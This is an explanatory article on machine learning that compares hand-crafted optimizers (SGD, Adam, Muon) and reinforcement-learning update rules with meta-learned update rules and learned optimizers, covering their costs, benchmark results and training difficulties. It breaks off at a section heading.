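# Learned and hand-crafted learning algorithms: what is gained and lost when the update rule is meta-learned

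## What is an update rule, and what does it mean to learn one?

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the model does its task well. The update rule is the function that determines each change. In most of machine learning, its input is the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the model's error would rise if that parameter increased. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the input is experience. Almost every update rule in wide use is hand-crafted, meaning that people designed it and wrote it as an explicit formula.

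The alternative is to train the update rule as well. Researchers try a candidate rule on many tasks, measure how well models learn with it, and adjust the rule so that they learn better. A learned learner is any system that acquired its way of learning through this process. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) traces the most general form of this idea, networks that modify their own weights, to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber between 1987 and 1993. Researchers hope to find rules that train models faster than any formula people have found, but nobody may be able to understand such a rule or predict where it will fail.

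### Four hand-crafted rules

Write $\theta_t$ for the parameters after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss (a number that measures the model's error), and $g_t$ for the gradient of $L$ at $\theta_t$, which in practice comes from a small random batch of training examples. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, g_t .$$

The number $\alpha$ is the learning rate, or step size. Choosing it is delicate. As Ruder (2016), in *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms*, explains, too small a value makes training painfully slow, and too large a value makes the loss bounce around its minimum or diverge. SGD also does badly in ravines, regions where the loss curves much more steeply in one direction than in another, because it zigzags between the steep walls and creeps along the floor. Momentum helps with this by accumulating past gradients:

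$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, m_t ,$$

with $\mu$ usually near 0.9. Gradients that keep pointing the same way add up, at $\mu = 0.9$ to as much as ten times a single gradient. Gradients that flip sign from step to step mostly cancel.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, also rescales the step for each parameter separately. It needs two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

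$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}),$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

All operations apply to each parameter separately, and $t$ starts at 1. The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba's default decay rates are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ for the average of the gradient and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ for the average of its square. Their default step size is $\alpha = 0.001$, and they set $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

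Two properties follow from the formula. First, multiplying every gradient by a hundred makes both $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ a hundred times larger, so the step stays the same (ignoring $\epsilon$). Second, a parameter moves by roughly $\alpha$ at most in one step, because $\hat m_t / \sqrt{\hat v_t}$ rarely exceeds one in magnitude. This limit makes a sensible $\alpha$ fairly easy to guess before training starts. Kingma and Ba point out an exception. When a gradient has been zero for a long time and suddenly becomes nonzero, the step is about $3.2\alpha$ at the default settings. A common variant, AdamW, also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

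Muon starts from the observation that most of a network's parameters sit in matrices. Any matrix $B$ factors as $P\Sigma Q^\top$, where $P$ and $Q$ have perpendicular columns of length one and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the amounts by which $B$ stretches space along different directions. For a weight matrix $W_t$ with gradient $G_t$, Muon computes

$$B_t = \mu B_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad U_t = \mathrm{Orth}(B_t) = PQ^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \alpha\, U_t .$$

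The middle step orthogonalises the momentum matrix: it sets every nonzero singular value to one, so that a few dominant directions no longer swallow the whole update. Computing the factorisation exactly at every training step would cost too much. Muon approximates it with a few Newton–Schulz steps, a procedure that needs only matrix multiplication. It first divides $B_t$ by its overall size, which brings all singular values to one or below, and then applies the same polynomial five times. The effect on each singular value $x$ is

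$$x \;\mapsto\; 3.4445\,x - 4.7750\,x^3 + 2.0315\,x^5 .$$

A singular value of 0.1, for example, goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. *Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials* (2025) reports that the values end up between 0.7 and 1.2 rather than at one, and that Muon's designers found no harm from this in small models. But *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes very small singular values as the method's key limitation. Five steps can multiply a value by at most about 485, so one that starts at 0.0001 reaches only 0.05.

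Muon applies only to the matrices in a network's hidden layers. According to the documentation for *Muon* in PyTorch, a widely used software library, users should leave biases and embeddings to a standard method such as AdamW. *MeqMuon* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 among the language models trained with Muon. In the paper's test on a 350-million-parameter model, Muon reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 16.04, against 17.02 for AdamW.

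The three coefficients in Muon's polynomial came from tuning, so even a hand-crafted update rule can contain numbers found by search. Going from there to learning the rule is a smaller step than it sounds.

### Rules for learning from reward

In reinforcement learning an agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and receives a reward $r$ and a new state. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

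$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes in 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes in 17. A value function gives the expected return from a state or, when written $Q(s,a)$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The same survey describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that takes the old policy parameters and the agent's state, action and reward, and returns new policy parameters. Such a function is an update rule in the same sense as Adam, but it takes different inputs.

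Agents must usually estimate values long before a game or task ends. Most algorithms therefore bootstrap: they update the estimate for one state from their own estimates for the states that follow. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained to play seven video games from the screen image alone, shows how. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$, it forms a target

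$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

and nudges $Q(s,a)$ towards it by reducing the squared difference. Half of that target is the network's own guess. In ordinary supervised learning the right answers stay put, whereas these shift as the network learns, and Mnih and colleagues warn that feedback loops can make training diverge. Their remedy was a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (theirs held the most recent million frames) from which the algorithm draws at random, so that a batch mixes old and new behaviour. Later versions add a target network, a copy of $Q$ used only for computing $y$. As *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes it, the copy keeps the targets fixed for a set number of steps before taking over the current parameters.

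Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $\hat A_t$ be the estimated advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the value function predicts for that state. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

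where the clip function holds $\rho_t$ between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.2$, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before earns nothing further, and neither does making a bad one less than 0.8 times as likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, gives the reason: without some such constraint, the policy would change far too much in one update.

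Both methods have two layers. A formula turns experience into a target or an objective, and an optimizer then uses the resulting gradient to change the parameters. Mnih and colleagues used RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, as the optimizer. Researchers can replace either layer with a learned one and keep the other unchanged.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

In a table of six common optimizers that *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) sets out, SGD and Adam among them, the rules differ only in which running sums or averages of past gradients and updates they use and how they combine them. Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed to let training find the combination. Write the rule as a function $F_\phi$ with adjustable numbers $\phi$ of its own, the meta-parameters, and choose them by

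$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, L_\tau(\theta_t)\right], \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + F_\phi(u_t).$$

Here $\tau$ is a task and $L_\tau$ is its loss. The input $u_t$ holds the information the rule uses, typically the current gradient and some summary of earlier ones. For SGD, $F_\phi(u_t)$ is $-\alpha g_t$. The right-hand formula is the inner loop, which is ordinary training of one model on one task for $T$ steps (the horizon), with the rule held fixed. The minimisation on the left is the outer loop, or meta-training, which adjusts $\phi$ so that inner loops drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the meta-training distribution, achieve lower loss on average. The meta-gradient gives the direction in which to change $\phi$.

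The weights $w_t$ express what "better" means. Counting only the final loss matches what most people want from training, but then only the last step of each run carries any information for the outer loop, so Andrychowicz and colleagues gave every step a weight of one. In one of their experiments the inner loop trained a network with 20 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits for 100 steps, and $\phi$ was the set of weights in a small recurrent network. Adam ran the outer loop. This is typical, and easy to overlook: the hand-crafted rule has moved up a level and still does the learning there. (Self-referential rules, which also change themselves, are an attempt to get rid of it.)

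*μLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a dataset, a loss function and a set of initial weights for a particular network. A wider network, a deeper one or a longer training run can therefore fall outside the meta-training distribution even if the data stay the same. Good performance outside that distribution is transfer, which Thérien and colleagues and many others call meta-generalization. Learned update rules have to rely on it because meta-training on full-sized models takes too much compute. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, meta-trained on four datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images, with a one-layer network of width 32, and used the resulting rules on language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

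### A rule with one learned number

The whole arrangement fits into an example small enough to solve by hand. Take the loss $f(x) = hx^2/2$, a parabola with its minimum at zero and curvature $h$. Its gradient is $hx$, so gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha h x_t = (1 - \alpha h)\,x_t .$$

Every step multiplies $x$ by the same factor. Training converges if that factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, that is, if $\alpha h$ lies between 0 and 2.

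Suppose the tasks are parabolas with curvatures $h$ from 1 to 4, and the only meta-parameter is $\alpha$. Each step multiplies the offset of $x$ from the minimum by $1 - \alpha h$. A small $\alpha$ makes slow progress at $h = 1$, while a large one overshoots at $h = 4$. Worst-case progress is fastest when the offset shrinks equally at both ends, so $1 - \alpha = 4\alpha - 1$, which gives $\alpha = 0.4$. The factor is then 0.6 at $h = 1$, $-0.6$ at $h = 4$, and closer to zero everywhere between. Ten steps reduce the distance from the minimum to at most about 0.6 per cent of its starting value.

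The outer-loop formula optimizes the average across tasks, not the worst case. Over a long horizon, with only the final loss counting, this makes little difference, because the slowest tasks dominate the average and the best $\alpha$ approaches 0.4. Over a single step, with curvatures spread evenly between 1 and 4, the best average comes at $\alpha \approx 0.33$, so the learned rule depends on the horizon even when the tasks stay the same.

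On a parabola of curvature 6, each step of the rule with $\alpha = 0.4$ multiplies the displacement of $x$ from the minimum by $1 - 2.4 = -1.4$. So $x$ lands on the other side of the minimum, farther away than before, and after ten steps it is about 29 times as far away as at the start. The meta-training results would not have revealed this problem, because the rule was the best possible on those tasks.

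This failure could have been predicted from the formula, because $\alpha$ is the only learned part and the condition $\alpha h < 2$ fails once $h$ reaches 5. A learned rule can be easy to understand, and its failures predictable, if little enough of it is learned. If thousands of learned weights replaced $\alpha$, we could not read such a condition off the formula.

### How much of the rule to learn

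Research on learned learners runs from that single number to systems in which people write almost nothing of the learning procedure.

The smallest part of an update rule that can be learned is the step size, which need not be constant. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes a design by Ravi and Larochelle in which a recurrent network sets the learning rate at each step from the gradient, the loss, the parameters and the previous rate. A larger change is to learn the loss function, so that a standard optimizer such as Adam minimizes a learned function instead of squared error or PPO's clipped objective. People must still choose the measure of success for the outer loop, because otherwise a loss that is zero everywhere would be a perfect solution.

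A learned optimizer replaces the formula that turns gradients into parameter changes. In the designs that Thérien and colleagues study, a small neural network runs once for every parameter at every step and outputs the direction and size of that parameter's change. Plain gradient descent with a positive step size always moves a parameter in the direction opposite to its current gradient, but such a rule can move it in either direction.

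Other rules set the training targets. A learned network replaces DQN's formula for $y$, taking in a stretch of the agent's experience and outputting targets for the agent's predictions or policy. Discovered RL rules, which are reinforcement learning rules produced by meta-training rather than written by a person, can take this form. It is debatable whether such a rule is more than a learned optimizer, because an ordinary optimizer still carries out the updates. But the rule determines what the agent should predict, which is arguably the larger part of a reinforcement learning algorithm.

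In the most extreme case, there is no separate update rule. An in-context learner's weights are fixed after meta-training, and it learns a new task through its activations, the temporary values inside the network, as examples arrive. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite work from 1990 in which fixed-weight recurrent networks adapted their behaviour.

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) also has an inner and an outer loop, but in its basic form the update rule remains hand-designed. The outer loop learns the initial parameters $\theta_0$, chosen so that a few steps of ordinary gradient descent suffice for a new task. On the parabolas above, MAML would find the starting point $x = 0$, which already solves every task, and would leave $\alpha$ unchanged. Thérien and colleagues instead treat the initial weights as part of the task, which the update rule has to work with.

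Some writing on AI alignment also uses "learned optimizer" in a different sense, for a trained model that itself searches among possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on some internal objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call such a model a mesa-optimizer and are concerned that its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. They explicitly set aside optimizers that come from meta-learning. A learned optimizer in the sense of Andrychowicz and colleagues maps gradients to parameter changes, need not search for anything, and is not used to run the trained model. Hubinger and colleagues do, however, cite the recurrent network of Andrychowicz and colleagues as evidence that a neural network can learn an optimization algorithm.

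## Why replace a rule that people designed?

The usual argument for learning the update rule is an analogy with computer vision. According to Clune (2019) in *AI-GAs*, researchers first tried to program vision by hand, which did not work well. They then designed features, such as detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to learn the features as well, and results improved. Andrychowicz and colleagues observed that people were still designing optimization algorithms by hand, and proposed learning those too. Lansdell and Kording (2018), in *Towards learning-to-learn*, add that there is no reason to think humans are especially good at designing learning procedures.

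The analogy is weakest in how much computation each example takes. A vision network can learn from millions of labelled images, whereas one example for an update rule is a whole training run. Learning has also not replaced human design everywhere else. Clune expected automated search to take over the design of network architectures, because it had already produced the best network on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Seven years later, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) described a language model of 1.6 trillion parameters that keeps the Transformer, an architecture people designed in 2017, and adds the company's own attention mechanisms.

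Clune also draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are by far the most effective in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. On this view, Adam's formula is human knowledge that meta-training could replace. But Adam is also a general method that exploits computation, since more computation lets it train a larger model for longer. Sutton's lesson therefore does not settle whether a given amount of computation is more useful in the outer loop or in a bigger inner loop. Clune says that meta-learning takes a lot of computation, and he expects hand-built systems to perform better in the near to middle term.

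### Fitting the rule to the tasks

A specialised rule can outperform a general-purpose one because it does not have to work on every task. This argument does not depend on historical trends. On the parabolas of the previous section, with curvatures from 1 to 4, ten steps of size 0.4 left at most 0.6 per cent of the distance to the minimum. A step size that must also handle curvatures up to 100 has to stay below 0.02, and the best worst-case choice is $2/101$. At curvature 1, ten steps of that size leave 82 per cent of the distance. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all possible problems, to argue that specialisation is the only general way to improve performance.

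Their learned optimizer beat SGD, Adam, RMSProp and a form of momentum on two kinds of task it was trained for, minimizing random quadratic functions of ten variables and training the small digit-recognition network. They tuned the learning rate of each hand-designed method for each problem but left other settings, such as Adam's decay rates, at a software library's defaults.

Tuning is itself a way of specialising a rule. An engineer who tries ten learning rates and keeps the best one has run a crude outer loop by hand. A learned rule therefore has to beat a well-tuned formula, which is much harder than beating one at its default settings.

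### Information that the formula leaves out

Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, an NVIDIA study, that AdamW ignores correlations across the rows and columns of a weight matrix because it treats each parameter separately. Its formula also ignores the type of layer and how much of the training run remains. A learned rule can take all of this as input. When Andrychowicz and colleagues moved to a network with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image, one learned rule for every parameter was no longer enough. They trained one rule for the convolutional layers and another for the rest, which suggests that the type of layer is useful information.

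People can design rules that use this information too. Muon works on whole matrices, as does SOAP, which rotates the gradient into coordinates where its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies an Adam-style update there, and rotates the result back. Learning-rate schedules account for training progress, typically by raising the rate at the start and lowering it later. The argument therefore supports richer rules, whether they are designed or learned. Learning might still be better at combining many inputs in ways that no designer would think to try.

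### Early attempts

The idea predates deep learning. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1990), in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, wanted a biologically plausible account of how the connections between neurons change. They wrote the change in a connection's strength $w$ as

$$\Delta w = F_\phi(\text{signals available at that connection}),$$

with the same function $F_\phi$ at many neurons, and proposed to fit $\phi$ by gradient descent or by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far. In 2000 Runarsson and Jonsson put a neural network in place of this simple function and evolved it. The evolved rules learned fast, but only on the class of problems for which evolution had tuned them.

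Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, built an in-context learner. It received examples of an unknown function one at a time, each with the correct answer to the previous example. Gradient descent in the outer loop adjusted its weights so that its errors fell quickly as it saw more examples. Their companion paper, *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, reports the experiments in detail. Of the architectures they tried, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose cells can hold a value over many steps, fully succeeded.

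The LSTM needed about ten examples to learn any of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR. Meta-training had taken 800 passes through 25,600 examples, or about 20 million examples. A larger LSTM learned quadratic functions of two variables from about 35 examples. Younger and colleagues found a four-digit binary code for the 16 functions in the Boolean learner's memory cells. The network had learned to identify which function it was seeing, and they note that this scheme could work only for small sets of functions.

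### The case for a formula

SGD takes one line to write and Adam takes a few. Anyone can implement them from the paper and run them on a new network immediately, without meta-training or a file of learned weights.

Hand-designed rules also take little computation to run, which is important for large models. According to Khona and colleagues, the running averages that an optimizer stores typically take up much more memory than the model, so engineers spread them across many processors. AdamW makes this easy because it updates each parameter separately. Muon stores less because it keeps no average of squared gradients, but it has to process each matrix whole, so NVIDIA's engineers had to write a distributed version to keep training efficient. A learned optimizer takes extra computation to run its own network.

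Hand-crafted rules also keep getting better, although by less than their inventors often report. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined claims that new rules train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each model size they fitted a curve to AdamW's results,

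$$\hat L(D) = a D^{-b} + c,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and $\hat L$ is the final loss. Suppose a rival reaches some loss after $D_{\text{new}}$ tokens, and AdamW would need $D_{\text{AdamW}}$ tokens to get there according to the curve. The speed-up is then $D_{\text{AdamW}} / D_{\text{new}}$.

Much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. Several earlier papers had run AdamW with a learning rate taken from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Wen, Hall and colleagues instead tuned every rule by the same procedure. They varied one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change met that threshold.

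No rule was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW tuned in this way. Rules that work on whole matrices, such as Muon and SOAP, were about 1.3 times as fast on the smaller models, and rules that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2. Lion, a rule of the second kind that was found by automated search, roughly matched AdamW and was never more than 5 per cent slower.

Tuning can also favour the established rule. *Modded-NanoGPT* is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes the contest's later records as so heavily optimized around Muon that a different rule can hardly beat them without extensive tuning. Learned rules probably have the same disadvantage, because researchers refined today's architectures and schedules while training with Adam and its relatives.

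### Do the gains survive at scale?

In tests by Wen, Hall and colleagues, the advantage shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters Muon's speed-up was only about 1.1 times. Muon averaged 66.98 on ten language benchmarks, against 67.15 for AdamW, so its lower loss brought no visible benefit there. Extrapolating from these runs, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

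However, in later and larger experiments with models of up to 72 billion parameters, Khona and colleagues found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. AdamW deteriorated at very large batch sizes, while the other two stayed efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens. The earlier extrapolation concerned a shorter training run under other conditions, so these results do not refute it. Khona and colleagues also set learning rates by matching the typical size of the updates across optimizers, which tests the baseline less thoroughly than tuning every setting would.

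Part of the shrinkage was also fixable. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, replaced weight decay with a constraint called Hyperball. It holds each weight matrix at its initial overall size $R$ and takes steps of a fixed relative length:

$$W_{t+1} = R\,\frac{W_t - \alpha R\,\hat u_t}{\lVert W_t - \alpha R\,\hat u_t \rVert}.$$

Here $\hat u_t$ is the update from Muon or Adam, rescaled to length one. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 per cent faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10 per cent faster. With Hyperball, the best learning rate also transferred better between networks of different depths. Between 4 and 512 layers, it varied by a factor of about three for AdamW and four for Muon, but only 1.4 with Hyperball.

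Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, kept weight decay but reduced it as the learning rate fell. With this change, Muon needed 264,000 steps on a 932-million-parameter model to reach a loss that had previously taken 374,000. Both runs used identical settings, so a retuned baseline might close some of the gap. Still, each of these changes takes only a few lines of code. A team that spends a year meta-training a rule to beat AdamW may find that AdamW is no longer the strongest baseline by the time they finish.

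All of these speed-ups are measured in tokens or steps, and a step can take longer under one rule than under another. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on small language and vision models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons at equal data. But by measured time AdamW did better on language, because the reference version of Muon spent over half of the training time on the update itself. Wen, Hall and colleagues cite work in which better code brought the overhead of such rules below 10 per cent. Poor settings also hurt Muon more. With one random draw from a fixed pool of settings, Muon was expected to fall 13.7 per cent short of the best validation result, compared with 7.5 per cent for AdamW.

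It is less clear what happens after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to particular uses. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that models pretrained with AdamW do better than those pretrained with Muon once there is enough pretraining data, and that larger models reach this point at fewer tokens per parameter. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) suggests the opposite. It tested models with 1.2 billion parameters, some of them pretrained on eight times the usual optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. With that much data, using Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning gave 33.8 per cent on a test of school mathematics, against 27.8 for AdamW in both. On three of four tests, Muon's lead was larger than with the usual amount of data. The two results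 are compatible if models of this size need still more data before AdamW overtakes Muon, but nobody has shown that they do.

### What large training runs use

In 2025 Wen, Hall and colleagues could name only one notable large model, Kimi K2, whose developers had not used AdamW or a close variant. Developers who publish their methods have since moved towards Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon, and reports that Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. DeepSeek-AI used Muon for most of DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version was trained on 33 trillion tokens, but kept AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation parameters.

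Its successor uses AdamW for even fewer parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a version of Muon that treats each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, as a separate matrix. Momentum followed by a balancing step replaces Adam for the embeddings and the output layer, which saves memory and worked better in the developers' tests.

Not every developer has moved away from AdamW. NVIDIA used it to train the 120-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 25 trillion tokens, a few months before its own researchers reported that Muon and SOAP do better. None of these runs used a learned optimizer, though developers who don't publish their training recipes may do something else.

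### Where the human choices go

Someone who meta-trains a rule still has to choose the tasks, the rule's inputs, and the objective of the outer loop. Clune discusses the objection that this only moves the burden from designing learning algorithms to designing environments. The objection fairly describes the early systems. Andrychowicz and colleagues picked the tasks, weighted every training step equally, gave the network only gradients as input, and multiplied its output by 0.1 in the digit-recognition experiment. Younger and colleagues called the preparation of the meta-training data "the key to meta-learning".

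One argument for meta-learning an update rule is that it leaves designers with easier choices. Andrychowicz and colleagues write that designers ordinarily derive a rule from the mathematical properties of a class of problems, whereas meta-training lets them specify the class by example. A laboratory that trains hundreds of similar weather models could use those training runs as tasks without having to explain why Adam is slow on them. This would save the laboratory work, provided that next year's models resemble this year's.

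Clune also proposes learning the tasks. An algorithm would generate the training environments and their rewards, and set the order in which a learner meets them. He considers this the hardest and least understood part of his programme, and one of its key questions is what the generator should optimise. Rewarding it for producing general intelligence would require a definition of intelligence and a way to measure it. Even a good measure would give almost no signal until the learner was already fairly capable. People would still have to choose the generator's objective, though that one choice could replace many smaller ones.

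## How is a neural update rule trained, and what does it cost?

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a learned optimizer from 2022 that several later designs build on. For each parameter of the model being trained, it runs a network with two hidden layers of four units each and fewer than 200 weights. It uses the same weights for every parameter, so the update rule stays the same size however large the model is.

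### One step, followed through

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.02 at the current step, and the optimizer's three running averages of its earlier gradients are all 0.01. The optimizer first updates these averages, which have decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, to 0.011, 0.0101 and 0.01001. The differences between them show that the gradient has just risen. The optimizer also keeps an average of the squared gradient, as Adam does, and averages of the squared gradients along each row and column of the weight matrix.

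It builds 39 input numbers from these, and Huang and colleagues list them all. They include the gradient, the weight's own value, the averages, and combinations such as momentum divided by the square root of the average squared gradient, which is nearly Adam's update. Eleven depend only on the step number $n$. These have the form $\tanh(n/\tau - 1)$, with $\tau$ from 1 to 100,000, and let the network distinguish early training from late.

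The network turns the 39 numbers into two, a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, and the weight changes by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}.$$

Both constants are usually 0.001. If the network outputs $d = 0.8$ and $m = 50$, the weight falls by $0.001 \times 0.8 \times e^{0.05}$, or about 0.00084. The sign of the update depends only on $d$, because the exponential is always positive. The small constants keep meta-training stable, since an untrained network with random outputs barely moves the weights. They also weaken the effect of $m$, which has to rise by about 693 to double the step.

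A network that copied the Adam-like input to $d$ and left $m$ at zero would behave much like Adam with a step size of 0.001. The outer loop therefore searches a space that includes a rule similar to a good hand-crafted one.

### From recurrent networks to small ones

The first designs had no such inputs. Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted to train models with tens of thousands of parameters, and a network that took all the gradients as input would have needed an enormous number of weights, so they applied one small LSTM to each parameter separately. Its only input was that parameter's gradient, and it had to build up anything like momentum in its own memory. A standard LSTM of the size they used, two layers of 20 units, stores 80 numbers for every parameter of the model.

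That design takes a lot of computation and has no way to coordinate updates across parameters. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017) addressed both problems with a hierarchy of three recurrent networks. The lowest had only ten units and ran for each parameter. The middle one ran once for each tensor (a weight matrix or a vector of biases), took the average state of the small networks below it as input, and sent a signal back to them. A single global network did the same for the tensor-level networks. The optimizer also used two ideas from hand-crafted rules, taking averages of the gradient over several timescales as input and splitting its output into a direction and a step length.

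With the running averages as inputs, the network needs less memory of its own. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) had found no application where recurrence was worth the extra computation, so they dropped it and used a plain network with one hidden layer of 32 units. The rule failed to converge when they removed the momentum inputs, but removing the step number made little difference.

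*VeLO* (2022) reintroduced recurrence through an LSTM that runs once per tensor, above a small non-recurrent network that runs once per parameter. A language model with a billion parameters may have only a few hundred tensors, so making the LSTM larger adds very little compute.

Moudgil and colleagues then reduced the learned part again. Their network has eight units per hidden layer, receives no inputs for training progress, and outputs only a direction. They rescale that output to a fixed typical size for each tensor, and the user chooses the learning rate and its schedule. On a language model of 30 million parameters, this version reached a validation loss of 3.812, while one that also predicted $m$ reached 3.900. Predicting $m$ was probably unnecessary because the rescaling cancels any factor shared by the whole tensor. A larger network with 32 units per layer also did worse, with a loss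 of 3.869.

The full Celo2 rule also orthogonalises the network's output with Muon's Newton–Schulz steps and uses Adam for embeddings and biases. The learned part therefore only supplies the matrix to be orthogonalised, for which Muon would use momentum.

### Why differentiating through training fails

The outer loop needs a meta-gradient. The direct way to get one is to treat the whole inner loop as a single long calculation and apply backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure that also produces ordinary gradients. Let $\theta_t$ stand for the model's parameters together with any running averages the rule keeps. Then

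$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\phi} = \left(I + \frac{\partial F_\phi}{\partial \theta_t}\right)\frac{d\theta_t}{d\phi} + \frac{\partial F_\phi}{\partial \phi}.$$

The last term is the direct effect of changing the meta-parameters $\phi$ at step $t$. The bracket carries forward the effect of having changed them at every earlier step. Over a run of $T$ steps, an early effect passes through almost $T$ brackets, all multiplied together. Metz and colleagues write out the case where the only meta-parameter is the step size $\alpha$ of gradient descent:

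$$\frac{dL(\theta_T)}{d\alpha} = -\,g_T^\top \sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\left(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}(I - \alpha H_j)\right) g_i ,$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures, at step $j$. On the parabola $hx^2/2$ from the first section, this reduces to $-h^2\, T\,(1-\alpha h)^{2T-1} x_0^2$. Take $\alpha = 0.4$ and start at $x_0 = 1$. With curvature 6, where training diverges, the derivative is about 215,000 after ten steps and more than $10^{32}$ after a hundred. With curvature 1 it is about $-0.0006$ after ten steps and smaller than $10^{-42}$ after a hundred. An outer loop that averaged over both tasks would in effect see only the diverging one.

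Neural networks add a further difficulty, because a tiny change in the update rule can produce a very different trained model. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with Adam, keeping all the randomness fixed and varying only the learning rate, between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs began alike but ended in drastically different models. The final loss as a function of $\phi$ then has near-vertical cliffs, and its derivative at a single point poorly predicts the effect of a finite change in $\phi$.

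Memory is a more mundane obstacle, because backpropagation has to store the model's state at every one of the $T$ steps.

### Why cutting the run short biases the rule

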